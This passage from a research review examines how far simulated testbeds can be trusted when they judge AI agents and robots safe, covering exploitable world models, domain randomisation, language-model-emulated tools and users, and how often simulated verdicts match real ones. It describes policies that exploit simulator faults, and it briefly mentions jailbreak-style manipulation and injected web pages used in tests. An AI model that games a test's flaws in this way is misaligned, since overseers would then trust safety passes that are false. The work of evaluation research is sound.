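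A common defence is to train several predictors and penalise the policy wherever they disagree, which should keep it away from situations the data don't cover. When Singh tried this with a larger simulator, the penalties outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode immediately, cutting episode length from 228 steps to one.

More accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. Singh made 18 copies of the original network and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 predicted that robot's movements better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh also took a policy already known to walk, ran it in each simulator, and measured how well it still walked. This check ranked the simulators much better than short-range accuracy did, but it may only have measured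 how far each copy had moved from the original. The audit also covers just one robot, whose MuJoCo model Singh built by hand, and Singh had no real robot to test.

A learned simulator can overestimate a policy's performance even if the policy was only tested in it, not trained in it. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates for robot manipulation in learned world models with those in a conventional simulator. Two of the world models systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. *GroundedDream* identifies training data made up mainly of successful demonstrations as a likely reason. This is the worst direction for error in a safety test because the least competent robots are overestimated the most.

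Could a better simulator rule out exploitation altogether? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mostly negative answer. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) although J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

J is again a policy's expected total reward. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, a simulator that doesn't give them all the same J must either rank every pair in the same order as reality or reverse at least one pair. This remains true among only the policies close to the best. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't establish how serious the reversal is or whether training would find it.

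The paper also works out when serious reversals are impossible. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces when it predicts a next state, and let ε be the largest reversal the developer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. No larger reversal can occur if the number of steps that effectively count is less than

√(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that gives 10 steps, which a robot receiving 50 commands a second takes in a fifth of a second. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a simulator may do far better in practice, but the guarantee covers only a small part of a long task, even when the simulator is very accurate.

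Another response is to use the search to find the simulator's faults. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), by researchers at Google, treats building a simulator as a game. One player adjusts the simulator, and the other looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. This should produce a simulator that is hard to exploit, not just accurate on average. But the second player needs some evidence of how each policy would perform in reality, and that evidence is missing for policies too dangerous to try, such as one that swings a hot pan over a baby.

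### Making the false parts useless to the agent

An older approach in robotics accepts that the simulator is wrong and makes its errors useless to the agent. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) notes that a simulator only needs to be right about the things the controller's behaviour depends on. The builder therefore models a small set of interactions that are sufficient for the task. Everything else in the simulation is arbitrary, and the builder varies it randomly between trials. A controller that relies on an arbitrary feature will do well in some trials and badly in others, so only controllers that ignore such features score well every time.

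Jakobi tested this on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. It had to drive up a T-shaped maze, pass a light on one side, remember which side, and turn that way at the junction. The simulation consisted of two straight corridors with no junction between them. After 40 to 60 centimetres, the program moved the robot from the first corridor to the middle of the second and placed it sideways. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so that controllers could not succeed by relying on them. The simulation took about 300 lines of code, and the controllers that did reliably well in it were also very robust on the real robot.

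The accurate parts need some variation too, because they are never perfectly accurate. Jakobi varied them only slightly, so that the controllers would tolerate small errors. The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments, he and his colleagues added the same extra noise to every trial, and this produced controllers that used the noise and failed on the real robot.

Jakobi's false walls are harmless because they behave unpredictably. This is almost the reverse of artificial viscosity, a false term that physicists can use because it behaves predictably.

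The method depends on the builder finding every arbitrary feature, and Jakobi admits that some are subtle. With too much variation, no successful controller may evolve. Randomising a feature also teaches the agent to ignore it, which limits the method's use for safety. If the burners in a simulated kitchen were hot or cold at random, whatever the position of the knob, a robot would learn to ignore the knob. The builder must therefore properly model anything the robot has to notice to avoid harm.

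Domain randomisation applies a similar idea to modern neural networks. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. These images varied so much that a real photograph was just one more variation, and the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Developers of walking robots now routinely randomise friction, masses, motor strength and delays during training.

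Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain what this does to the selection effect. Suppose a developer draws n versions of the simulator at random, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average score in them of a policy with settings θ. For a policy fixed in advance, this average is an unbiased estimate of its score across all possible versions. For a policy chosen because it did best in those n versions, it is not:

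E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵₙ(θ)]

On the left, the policy can adapt to the particular versions the developer drew, whereas on the right it has to do well across all versions. The difference shrinks on average as n grows. Muratore and colleagues estimated this bias during training, stopped when it was small enough, and transferred the policies to two real balancing devices without any real data. Their calculation assumes that the real device is like one of the random versions.

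That assumption is doubtful when all the versions share a fault. In the example with 1,000 policies, suppose that wrong parameter values, such as those for friction, cause an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the contact law used in every version causes one with a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, as before. Averaging over 25 random versions cuts the first part to 0.8 points but leaves the second at 3. The winner's overestimate falls from 16 points to about 10, and adding more versions cannot bring it below 9.7. Domain randomisation therefore reduces the error from wrong parameter values, within the range the developer chose, but doesn't correct an equation that every version shares.

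Training an agent across many versions of a simulation doesn't necessarily prevent rare disasters, because the training usually maximises average performance. A policy that does slightly better than a safer one in 99 versions of a kitchen but burns somebody in the hundredth may still have the higher average, unless the penalty for a burn is very large.

Developers can choose better ranges if they have results from real trials. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a method that trains a policy in simulation, tries it on the real robot and uses the policy's score to adjust the ranges for the next round. This is a sensible way to teach a robot to swing a pendulum, but developers can't use it for tasks that are too dangerous to try on the real robot.

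People who test finished agents can use the technique without any training, by changing the arbitrary parts of the testbed and checking whether the verdict changes. If a robot stops short of the cat with every plausible value for the door's friction and the camera's delay, its pass doesn't depend on those values. If it passes with only one value for the friction or the delay, the testers need to measure the real value.

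### Actions nobody recorded

Singh's robot, whose simulator had never seen a fall, is an example of what Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call the action-coverage gap. A world model usually learns from recordings of somebody acting, such as a human driver. From these it estimates

p(o′ | o, a)

which is the probability of observing o′ next, given the current observation o and the action a. The estimate is reliable only for combinations of situation and action that occur often enough in the recordings. A new agent may choose others. Human drivers hardly ever steer into oncoming traffic on a clear road, so a model trained on their journeys has little basis for predicting what would happen if a self-driving car did.

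Equations for mass and force still apply to an unusual action, though they can be wrong about it. A learned model may instead produce a convincing video in which the oncoming cars fade away. People also avoid dangerous actions, so the recordings a model learns from contain few examples of the actions that matter most in a safety test. Recordings of ordinary kitchens, for example, would show thousands of microwave doors closing but almost none closing on a cat.

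Oefinger and colleagues propose a standard for deciding when a verdict from such a simulator may count as evidence. It has five levels, and a simulator has to satisfy each one before moving up to the next:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and holds together over time |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
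| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator detects and refuses cases outside them |
| L3 | Testers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the agent |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, agents that do well in the simulator also do well in reality |

The verdict is not valid before L2, and it is evidence of safety only at L4. This fits Parker's view that a model is adequate only in a given context, except that here the training data set the limits of that context and somebody has to discover them.

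To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They gave each one 400 driving scenes with a commanded manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and used a separate program to work out which manoeuvre the generated video showed. Vista did better on the standard measures of visual quality, but Epona followed commands much better:

| | Vista | Epona |
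|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Time before the average distance exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

A developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse simulator for testing. Even Epona stays within half a lane for only 3.2 seconds, or about 44 metres for a car at 50 kilometres an hour. Two models are too few to show how often a better-looking simulator follows commands less accurately. The program that read the videos was off by an average of 0.77 metres on real footage, which is too little to explain the difference.

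Neither model reached L2. The test compared the generated path with the command, so it doesn't show whether a real car would have moved that way, and neither model could reject unfamiliar cases. Oefinger and colleagues say that no general method yet exists for detecting such cases across different kinds of robot, and that L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce. They also say that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

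L4 also has to be measured again if developers start training in the same simulator. If 20 existing policies rank the same in a world model and on real robots, that is good evidence that the model will correctly rank a 21st policy built in a similar way. It is not good evidence for a policy trained in the model for a million simulated hours, because that training pushes the policy towards the model's mistakes. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise notes that a learned simulator with exploitable faults may still be useful for ranking policies over short periods, but unsafe for training them without supervision. A developer who wants to keep a testbed's results credible should therefore train the agent somewhere else.

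## Whether language models can stand in for people and tools

Many learned simulators for robots and cars generate video. Language models can similarly simulate conversations and software. Given a written description, a language model can play an impatient customer, a suicidal teenager, a head of state or a bank's payment system. Many testbeds for software agents now rely on this technique because writing the description takes minutes, while programming a working copy of the payment system could take weeks. But like the video generators, a language model contains no equations that restrict its output to what could really happen. On Winsberg's view, people could still trust it if language models had played these roles well before, but their record varies considerably from one role to another.

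### Tools that exist only as descriptions

Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, used the technique for safety testing in a system called ToolEmu. A tester who wants to know whether an agent would send money to the wrong person would normally need a working copy of a bank. ToolEmu replaces the bank with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. A test runs as follows:

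1. The tester describes each tool, including what information it takes and what it returns, but writes no code for it.
2. The agent receives an instruction that leaves something important open, such as a request to pay Alex the rent.
3. Whenever the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 reads the description and the record so far, and writes a reply that the tool might have given.
4. When the agent has finished, GPT-4 reads the whole record under different instructions and judges whether the agent did anything dangerous.

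In an adversarial version, GPT-4 is also told which failure the tester is worried about, and it sets up circumstances that make that failure more likely. For example, it might put two people called Alex in the contact list.

Ruan and colleagues wrote 144 test cases for 36 sets of tools. Human judges agreed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. In the rest, an emulated tool had behaved unrealistically or GPT-4 had misjudged the run. Ruan and colleagues also tried to reproduce seven severe failures by agents using a command line on a real machine, and succeeded with six. This took eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes in ToolEmu.

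That is a respectable record for finding failures, but it doesn't show how many failures ToolEmu missed or how often an emulated tool does what the real one would have done. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured the second directly by using tools that exist as working programs. The study took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds and one for logging in by phone. For each call, a language model received all the stored data, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The study then compared these predictions with what happened when the program ran.

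The seven models they tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a call changed nothing, the models got the data right at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got all of the data right in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 100 calls for each number of changes:

| Stored values that the call changed | Gemini 3.1 Pro: correct reply | Gemini 3.1 Pro: correct data | All seven models: correct data |
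|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 89% | 24% | 6–24% |

A reply counts as correct only if it matches the program's reply exactly, so these scores understate how good the replies are. Scores showed a similar partial recovery at seven changes in the original test by Liu and colleagues, who attribute it to repetitive operations, such as marking seven days in a row as unavailable in a calendar.

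The difference between the two Gemini columns matters most for safety testing. An agent sees the reply but not the data behind it. If the agent returns rented equipment and the reply confirms the return, neither the agent nor a tester reading the conversation will notice that the simulated records still list the equipment as rented out. The error shows up only if a later call depends on those records.

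Some of the models' mistakes would do little harm in a safety test. In one example, logging in changes five values, including the exact time, and all seven models got the time wrong because only a running clock could supply it. But such values were involved in no more than 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of those failures.

Other mistakes could change whether an agent is judged safe. When one call submitted three valid records of wildlife sightings, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes. If an emulated bank refused a dangerous transfer for a similarly mistaken reason, no simulated money would be lost, and a poorly designed scoring rule would record the run as safe.

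Errors also accumulate over a long test. Gemini gets 81% of calls that change one value right, so its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%, if errors are independent. ToolEmu's emulator has a harder task in one way, because it doesn't have the tool's code and must infer the stored data from the conversation. Its task is easier when the tool doesn't exist yet, because its replies only need to be plausible and consistent. All seven models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. Still, storing and updating records doesn't require a language model, so testers can often use an ordinary database for the records and the model only for free text.

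### Simulated users

Many failures depend on what a person tells the agent over several messages. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated both the tools and the person using the agent in *HAICOSYSTEM*. They prepared 132 scenarios in seven areas, including healthcare, finance and education. They wrote 21 themselves and had GPT-4o turn examples from earlier datasets into the other 111, which they checked by hand. In one scenario, a person tries to get a controlled drug from an online medical service. In another, a data analyst wants the agent to leave out inconvenient results and email the rest to investors.

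GPT-4o simulated the user and the tools, and scored the runs. The simulated user had a personality and a goal, either harmless or malicious, which the agent could not see. The user could not see the agent's tools or what they returned. Each of the twelve models had 660 runs, with five different users for each scenario. On average, the agents did something risky in 62% of their runs.

To check the simulation, annotators read 100 randomly chosen runs. They judged the user believable in 92 and the tools free of critical errors in 94. Their instructions told them to accept unnatural behaviour as believable if it fitted the scenario, such as an odd trick for getting round an agent's safeguards. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science, and they compared the simulated people with their own expectations rather than with real patients or analysts. Zhou, Kim and colleagues warn against concluding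 that simulated users can fully replace real ones.

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people who talked to the same agent. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer and an ordinary database keeps the records. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state and, in some tasks, give the customer certain information. The tasks are harmless, so real people can safely play the customer.

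In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the model that played the customer. The same agent succeeded in 67% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

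These averages are close, but the differences are larger at particular levels of difficulty. In the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. In the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first difference comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with the simulated customer, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs in about a third of cases. A second set of simulated runs would therefore probably have produced some successes too. There were also only three tasks at each level of difficulty, so one unusual task could change the result for that level considerably.

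The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Its success rates differed from the simulated ones by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Testing the agent only on the simulated customer would not have revealed these disparities.

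*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, all 165 tasks and 31 simulators. It combines six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four measures cover how the customers behave, one covers the agent's success rates, and one covers the ratings customers give afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

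They describe simulated users as an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. Simulated customers are more cooperative and tend to give all the necessary information at the start. When the agent makes a mistake, they quietly try something else, whereas people complain. Simulated customers also give higher ratings. Work on other tasks has found similar problems. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour for 24 simulators in coding and writing, including behaviour that the simulators had made up. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which simulated users are too predictable and too well organised.

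How human a simulated user sounds is a poor guide to whether it gives the right test result. GPT-4o sounded very unlike a human customer, scoring 31.5 for communication style, while groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by only 9.6 points on average, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. With HumanLike-7B, a model trained specially to behave like a person, the difference was 22 points. Similarly, the better-looking driving model was worse at following commands.

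However, GPT-4o's good result calls for some caution. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks. On such tasks, the customer's behaviour can hardly affect the score, so simulated and human customers will tend to produce similar scores. The human participants were also paid to request refunds or flights they didn't want, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

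These findings suggest that tests with well-meaning simulated users are often too lenient. In HAICOSYSTEM, such users sometimes helped the agent avoid harm by giving it information it lacked. A real patient might not think to mention an allergy, and an agent that relied on being told could then order the wrong drug.

### Patients in crisis

It would be unethical to send a suicidal person to an untested chatbot to find out whether it responds safely. *VERA-MH* (2026) instead tests chatbots with simulated people who have suicidal thoughts, and reports results for models from four major providers. It covers only suicide risk so that clinicians can define a safe response fairly precisely. It tests only whether a chatbot is safe, not whether talking to it makes people feel better.

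In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced mental health clinicians checked the test by rating the simulated conversations for safety. The researchers compared these ratings with one another and with those of a language model acting as judge. They also examined how realistic the simulated users were. This is a better check than the one for HAICOSYSTEM, because clinicians have talked to many people in crisis. But it still compares the simulated patients with expert opinion rather than with what real patients say to chatbots. People might tell a chatbot things they would never tell a clinician, or hide things from it that a clinician would notice in their face.

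If simulated patients are as forthcoming as the simulated customers in the customer-service studies, they will disclose their intentions earlier and more clearly than many real people do. A chatbot could then pass the test by responding well to explicit statements and still miss a real person who only mentions giving away their dog.

Another method uses recorded messages instead of simulated patients. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) collected more than 2,000 messages from 12 public mental health datasets, sorted them into six kinds of crisis, and used an expert-designed protocol to judge how five language models responded. The wording of these messages doesn't depend on how a simulator portrays a patient, but they can't react to the chatbot's answer, so this method can't show what happens if the person becomes angry, changes the subject or stops replying. OpenAI makes a related compromise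 when it replays real conversations with simulated tool responses.

### Leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers also have language models play governments. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that leading models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models' tendencies in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

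A defence ministry might use such a game to study what a model would recommend as an adviser, or what a foreign president would do. In the first case, the model's decisions are real, and only the crisis and the opponent are simulated. In the second, the model stands in for a person, so someone has to compare its decisions with a person's.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), which both 2026 works cite, made a comparison of this kind. It had 214 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and gave language models the same crisis. The experts and models agreed considerably at a high level but differed in many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed with each other far too readily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive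 sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions.

That last result is a serious problem for testing an agent against a range of opponents. A tester could write fifty different biographies for the enemy leader and in effect test the agent against the same leader fifty times. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. The experts' decisions are also only a partial check, because the experts knew that nobody would die. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no real case to compare with either the experts' decisions or the models'.

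### What a plausible performance is worth

Critics think developers put too much weight on how human the simulated people seem. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that a language model can write what a frightened voter might say yet make decisions in a way no voter does. A short description of a person fits many ways of deciding, and the model may fill the gaps with stereotypes. Small changes to the wording can then change the outcome, and a researcher may mistake this for an effect of the policy she is studying. They also point out that people's behaviour depends heavily on rules, prices and what information reaches them, which a simulation made only of conversations leaves out.

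In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue that a simulation that reproduces a known pattern of behaviour can't show what would happen under a new policy unless its inner workings plausibly correspond to the real causes. They use the example of a slide rule, which is two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. It multiplies numbers correctly, but not the way people do, so it can't show which mistakes tired children make.

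Artificial viscosity shows that this requirement is too strict as a general rule. But physicists who use it can rely on the conservation laws, and nobody has found a comparable law for conversations. A tester who asks a language model to play a new kind of patient has no guarantee that the model will reproduce the features that matter, so trust in the result depends almost entirely on comparisons with real people.

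Caban adds that errors build up across a test. A typical benchmark has a set of tasks, a simulated user and a scoring method, and each may lose some of what the test should measure. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares that survive, Caban proposes that

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, this gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb, and its accuracy depends on how the errors are related. Suppose the shares refer to runs, and a run is useful only if all three parts are sound. The useful share then ranges from 25%, if the faults overlap as little as possible, to 70%, if they overlap as much as possible. As under the rule that Singh and colleagues propose, a good score on one part can't make up for a fault in another. For example, perfect agreement among three judges doesn't make up for a conversation that no real customer would have had.

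Defenders reply that many uses don't require an accurate copy of a person. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a project of about 16 months with a university's emergency planners, who had to prepare for an evacuation of the graduation ceremony. The researchers built a simulation that grew to 13,000 agents moving through the crowd and talking to each other. The planners used it to find weak points rather than to forecast how an evacuation would go, and it influenced how they trained volunteers, planned evacuations and thought about infrastructure. The researchers began with situations that the planners could compare with reality, because otherwise the planners wouldn't have taken the later results seriously.

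This is good evidence that planners can find such a simulation useful, but weaker evidence that its emergencies are realistic. A team can be satisfied with a simulation even if it leads them to send volunteers to the wrong exit. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that predictions about rejected alternatives can't be checked in the usual way, because those alternatives never happen. They propose that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. The same rule would make sense for a company that tests its chatbot on patients it has simulated itself.

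The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different uses in mind. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) distinguishes simulation, prediction and experimental infrastructure as roles for AI in research, and argues that each needs its own kind of validation. The critics' objections are strongest when researchers use simulated people to predict how often something will happen. They matter much less when a simulated person only has to provoke a failure, because that person has to do the things that could trigger it but doesn't need to be realistic in other ways.

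Some evidence suggests that simulated users provoke failures that simpler tests miss. Zhou, Kim and colleagues tested scenarios from three collections of known tricks for misleading chatbots, both as a single message and as a conversation over several turns. GPT-4-turbo was more likely to do something risky in the conversation for two of the three collections. It may have been trained to resist the published messages, but a simulated user can change tactics when the first attempt fails.

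### Confirming a failure and confirming a pass

When a simulated user provokes a failure, the tester has a record of everything that led up to it. The agent in that record is the real one, so only its surroundings are in doubt. A reviewer can check whether a real person could have written the messages, whether a real tool could have given the replies, and whether what the agent then did was harmful. If all three are true, the agent can fail in this way, even if the simulator is generally poor. Where the tools exist, the tester can also repeat the run with them, as Ruan and colleagues did on a real command line.

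The reviewer needs to know the subject. A programmer can see that a command would delete the wrong files, but it may take a clinician to see that no real patient would talk the way a simulated one does. Confirming a failure also doesn't show how common it is. The 62% figure in HAICOSYSTEM comes from scenarios that researchers designed to be dangerous, and ordinary users would cause trouble much less often.

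If a simulated trial produces no failures, however, reading the records can't reveal which cases are missing. Suppose that 5% of people in crisis only hint at their intentions, and that a chatbot misses the danger every time they do. It would fail in about 50 of 1,000 conversations with real people in crisis. Suppose also that the simulated patients are more forthcoming, so each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of merely hinting. The chance that 1,000 simulated conversations contain no failures is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A clinician could read every conversation, find each patient believable and each response excellent, and approve a chatbot that misses the danger in 5% of real people in crisis.

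A single confirmed failure shows that the probability of a real user doing something that makes the agent fail is greater than zero. But even if a tester could establish that this probability is exactly zero for simulated users, that would put no limit on the probability for real users without separate evidence that simulated users do everything real users do, and roughly as often. The comparisons on τ-bench provide some evidence of this kind for simulated customers, much of it unfavourable, but there is hardly any for simulated patients or presidents.

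Testers can still make a passing result more informative. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested web-search agents by adding one unreliable page, written by a language model, to otherwise genuine search results. An agent might pass simply because a test case was too weak to make any agent fail, so they first ran each case on a baseline agent and kept it only if that agent failed with the unreliable page and behaved properly without it. This left 300 cases, and in one setup an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the time.

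Because the baseline agent failed each of the 300 cases, a new agent's passing them all is good evidence that it handles these cases better than the baseline did. But the filter also removes every case the baseline handled well, and the new agent might have failed some of those. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping any case that at least one of several quite different agents fails, though this still leaves out cases that only the new agent would fail.

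## How often simulated verdicts match real ones

Researchers can check how well a simulated pass predicts a real one by running the same test in both settings. They can do this only where a real failure is harmless or someone has already accepted the risk. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests of light bulbs, robot arms that move cans and fruit, and chatbots that a company already planned to release.

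### How to measure agreement

Robot studies mostly report correlations. A rank correlation compares two orderings, such as five policies ranked by success in simulation and by success in reality. Spearman's version is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. With only five policies, a random order scores 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so a single score of that size is weak evidence. Kendall's version is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Many papers also give the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a plot of real against simulated success fits a straight line.

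A correlation doesn't show whether the simulator is too lenient. Take three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 90% |

All three correlations are a perfect 1. But if the pass mark is 65%, the simulator clears B and C, and neither should pass.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures that deal with verdicts directly. V_sim and V_real are the verdicts on the same scenario in simulation and in the target:

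verdict fidelity = P(V_sim = V_real)

false clearance risk = P(V_real = fail | V_sim = pass)

Suppose a simulator passes 900 of 1,000 trials, and 45 of those 900 fail in reality. Of the 100 it fails, 60 also fail in reality. The two verdicts agree in 855 + 60 = 915 trials, so verdict fidelity is 91.5%, while the false clearance risk is 45/900, or 5%. These figures exclude trials without a usable verdict on both sides, so testers also have to report how many they excluded, because they could otherwise improve their results by discarding unfavorable trials.

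For rare failures, researchers usually measure how far a forecast rate is from the real rate. The multiplicative error is the larger of f/r and r/f, where f is the forecast rate and r is the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 responses has an error of 1.5 whether the real rate is 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Like the performance gap, this measure treats overly optimistic and overly pessimistic forecasts the same.

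### Lights that had not gone out yet

Zhan and colleagues compared SimuHome, a published simulator for smart-home agents, with a real home run by Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. They gave both the same commands and judged each trial in four ways:

- Completion: whether the reply to the command already shows the change.
- Reported state: whether the software lists the light as on or off, as it should, when somebody checks a set time later.
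- Observable effect: whether a camera sees the change at that time.
- Settled outcome: whether the light is in the right state once everything has had time to finish.

The camera's evidence counted only if the camera had first distinguished a lit lamp from an unlit one. When daylight or dusk made that impossible, the trial got no verdict.

In 240 trials with a single light, SimuHome recorded a pass on all four counts every time. The real home did not:

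| What the testers checked | Real failures among 240 simulated passes | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 240 | 100% |
| Reported state | 20 | 8.3% |
| Observable effect | 42 | 17.5% |
| Settled outcome | 0 | 0% |

The camera showed failures only after commands to switch a light off, and only when the check came within a quarter of a second. All 20 failures of reported state came at the shortest delay, 0.05 seconds. In a pilot, the testers sent five "off" commands and checked after a tenth of a second. The software usually reported the light as off, but the camera showed it still on all five times. Zhan and colleagues attribute the problem to simulators treating success as a fixed state, whereas a real lamp takes time to respond.

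The 17.5% depends on how many of the 240 checks came early, so it is not the chance that a smart light fails. A test with longer delays would have given a lower figure. Timing can also matter within a simulator. In SimuHome, waiting three seconds before scoring raised one agent's success with lights from 44% to 62%.

A quarter-second delay hardly matters for a lamp, but some delays were much longer. After someone switched on a television without using the software, its reported state stayed wrong in every trial, and for at least about 160 seconds in the two trials that allowed a clean measurement. An agent relying on that report would have treated the television as off.

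After the 240 scripted trials, Zhan and colleagues let an agent choose the commands and found a similar pattern. In 32 trials that had passed in the simulator, the camera recorded 12 failures, the reported state was wrong in 4, and the settled outcome was always right. A second agent was harder to evaluate because it took the expected action in only 23 of 32 physical trials. If an agent acts differently in the simulator and in the house, a difference in the verdicts doesn't show that the simulator is wrong about either action.

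A second simulator, S5-HES, was also run on 160 of the stored physical trials, and it never disagreed with SimuHome where both could give a verdict. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't judge reported state or observable effect in the 40 trials with the shortest delay, 0.05 seconds. That left 120 trials for those two checks. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial cut the camera's false clearance risk from 18.75% (30/160) to 17.5% (21/120), but all of that improvement came from dropping the 40 trials, and S5-HES detected nothing that SimuHome had missed.

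### Predicting the false clearances

If a simulator's mistakes follow a pattern, testers may be able to allow for them. Zhan and colleagues built a risk profile from 1,070 usable comparisons, drawn from 586 trials over nine sessions. The profile sorts past passes by what the testers checked, the direction or stage of the action, and the route the command took through the home. If k of n passes in a class turned out to be failures, the forecast risk for the next pass in that class is (k + ½)/(n + 1).

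They locked the profile and tested it on a route for which it had no physical measurements, where opening or closing a door makes a sensor switch a lamp. In the first test, which had 36 trials over three sessions, the camera caught 7 failures and the reported state was wrong in 12 trials. In the second, which had 96 trials over eight sessions, the camera caught 31 failures and the reported state was wrong in 41 trials. The settled outcome was right every time.

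They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecast | First three sessions | Next eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every pass as 99% safe | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rate for the route and delay, whatever the testers checked | 0.162 | 0.200 |
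| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Table of each device's past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The profile beat the forecast based only on route and delay in all eleven sessions. Assuming every pass was correct did worst in both tests, and in the second it did worse than always predicting 50%.

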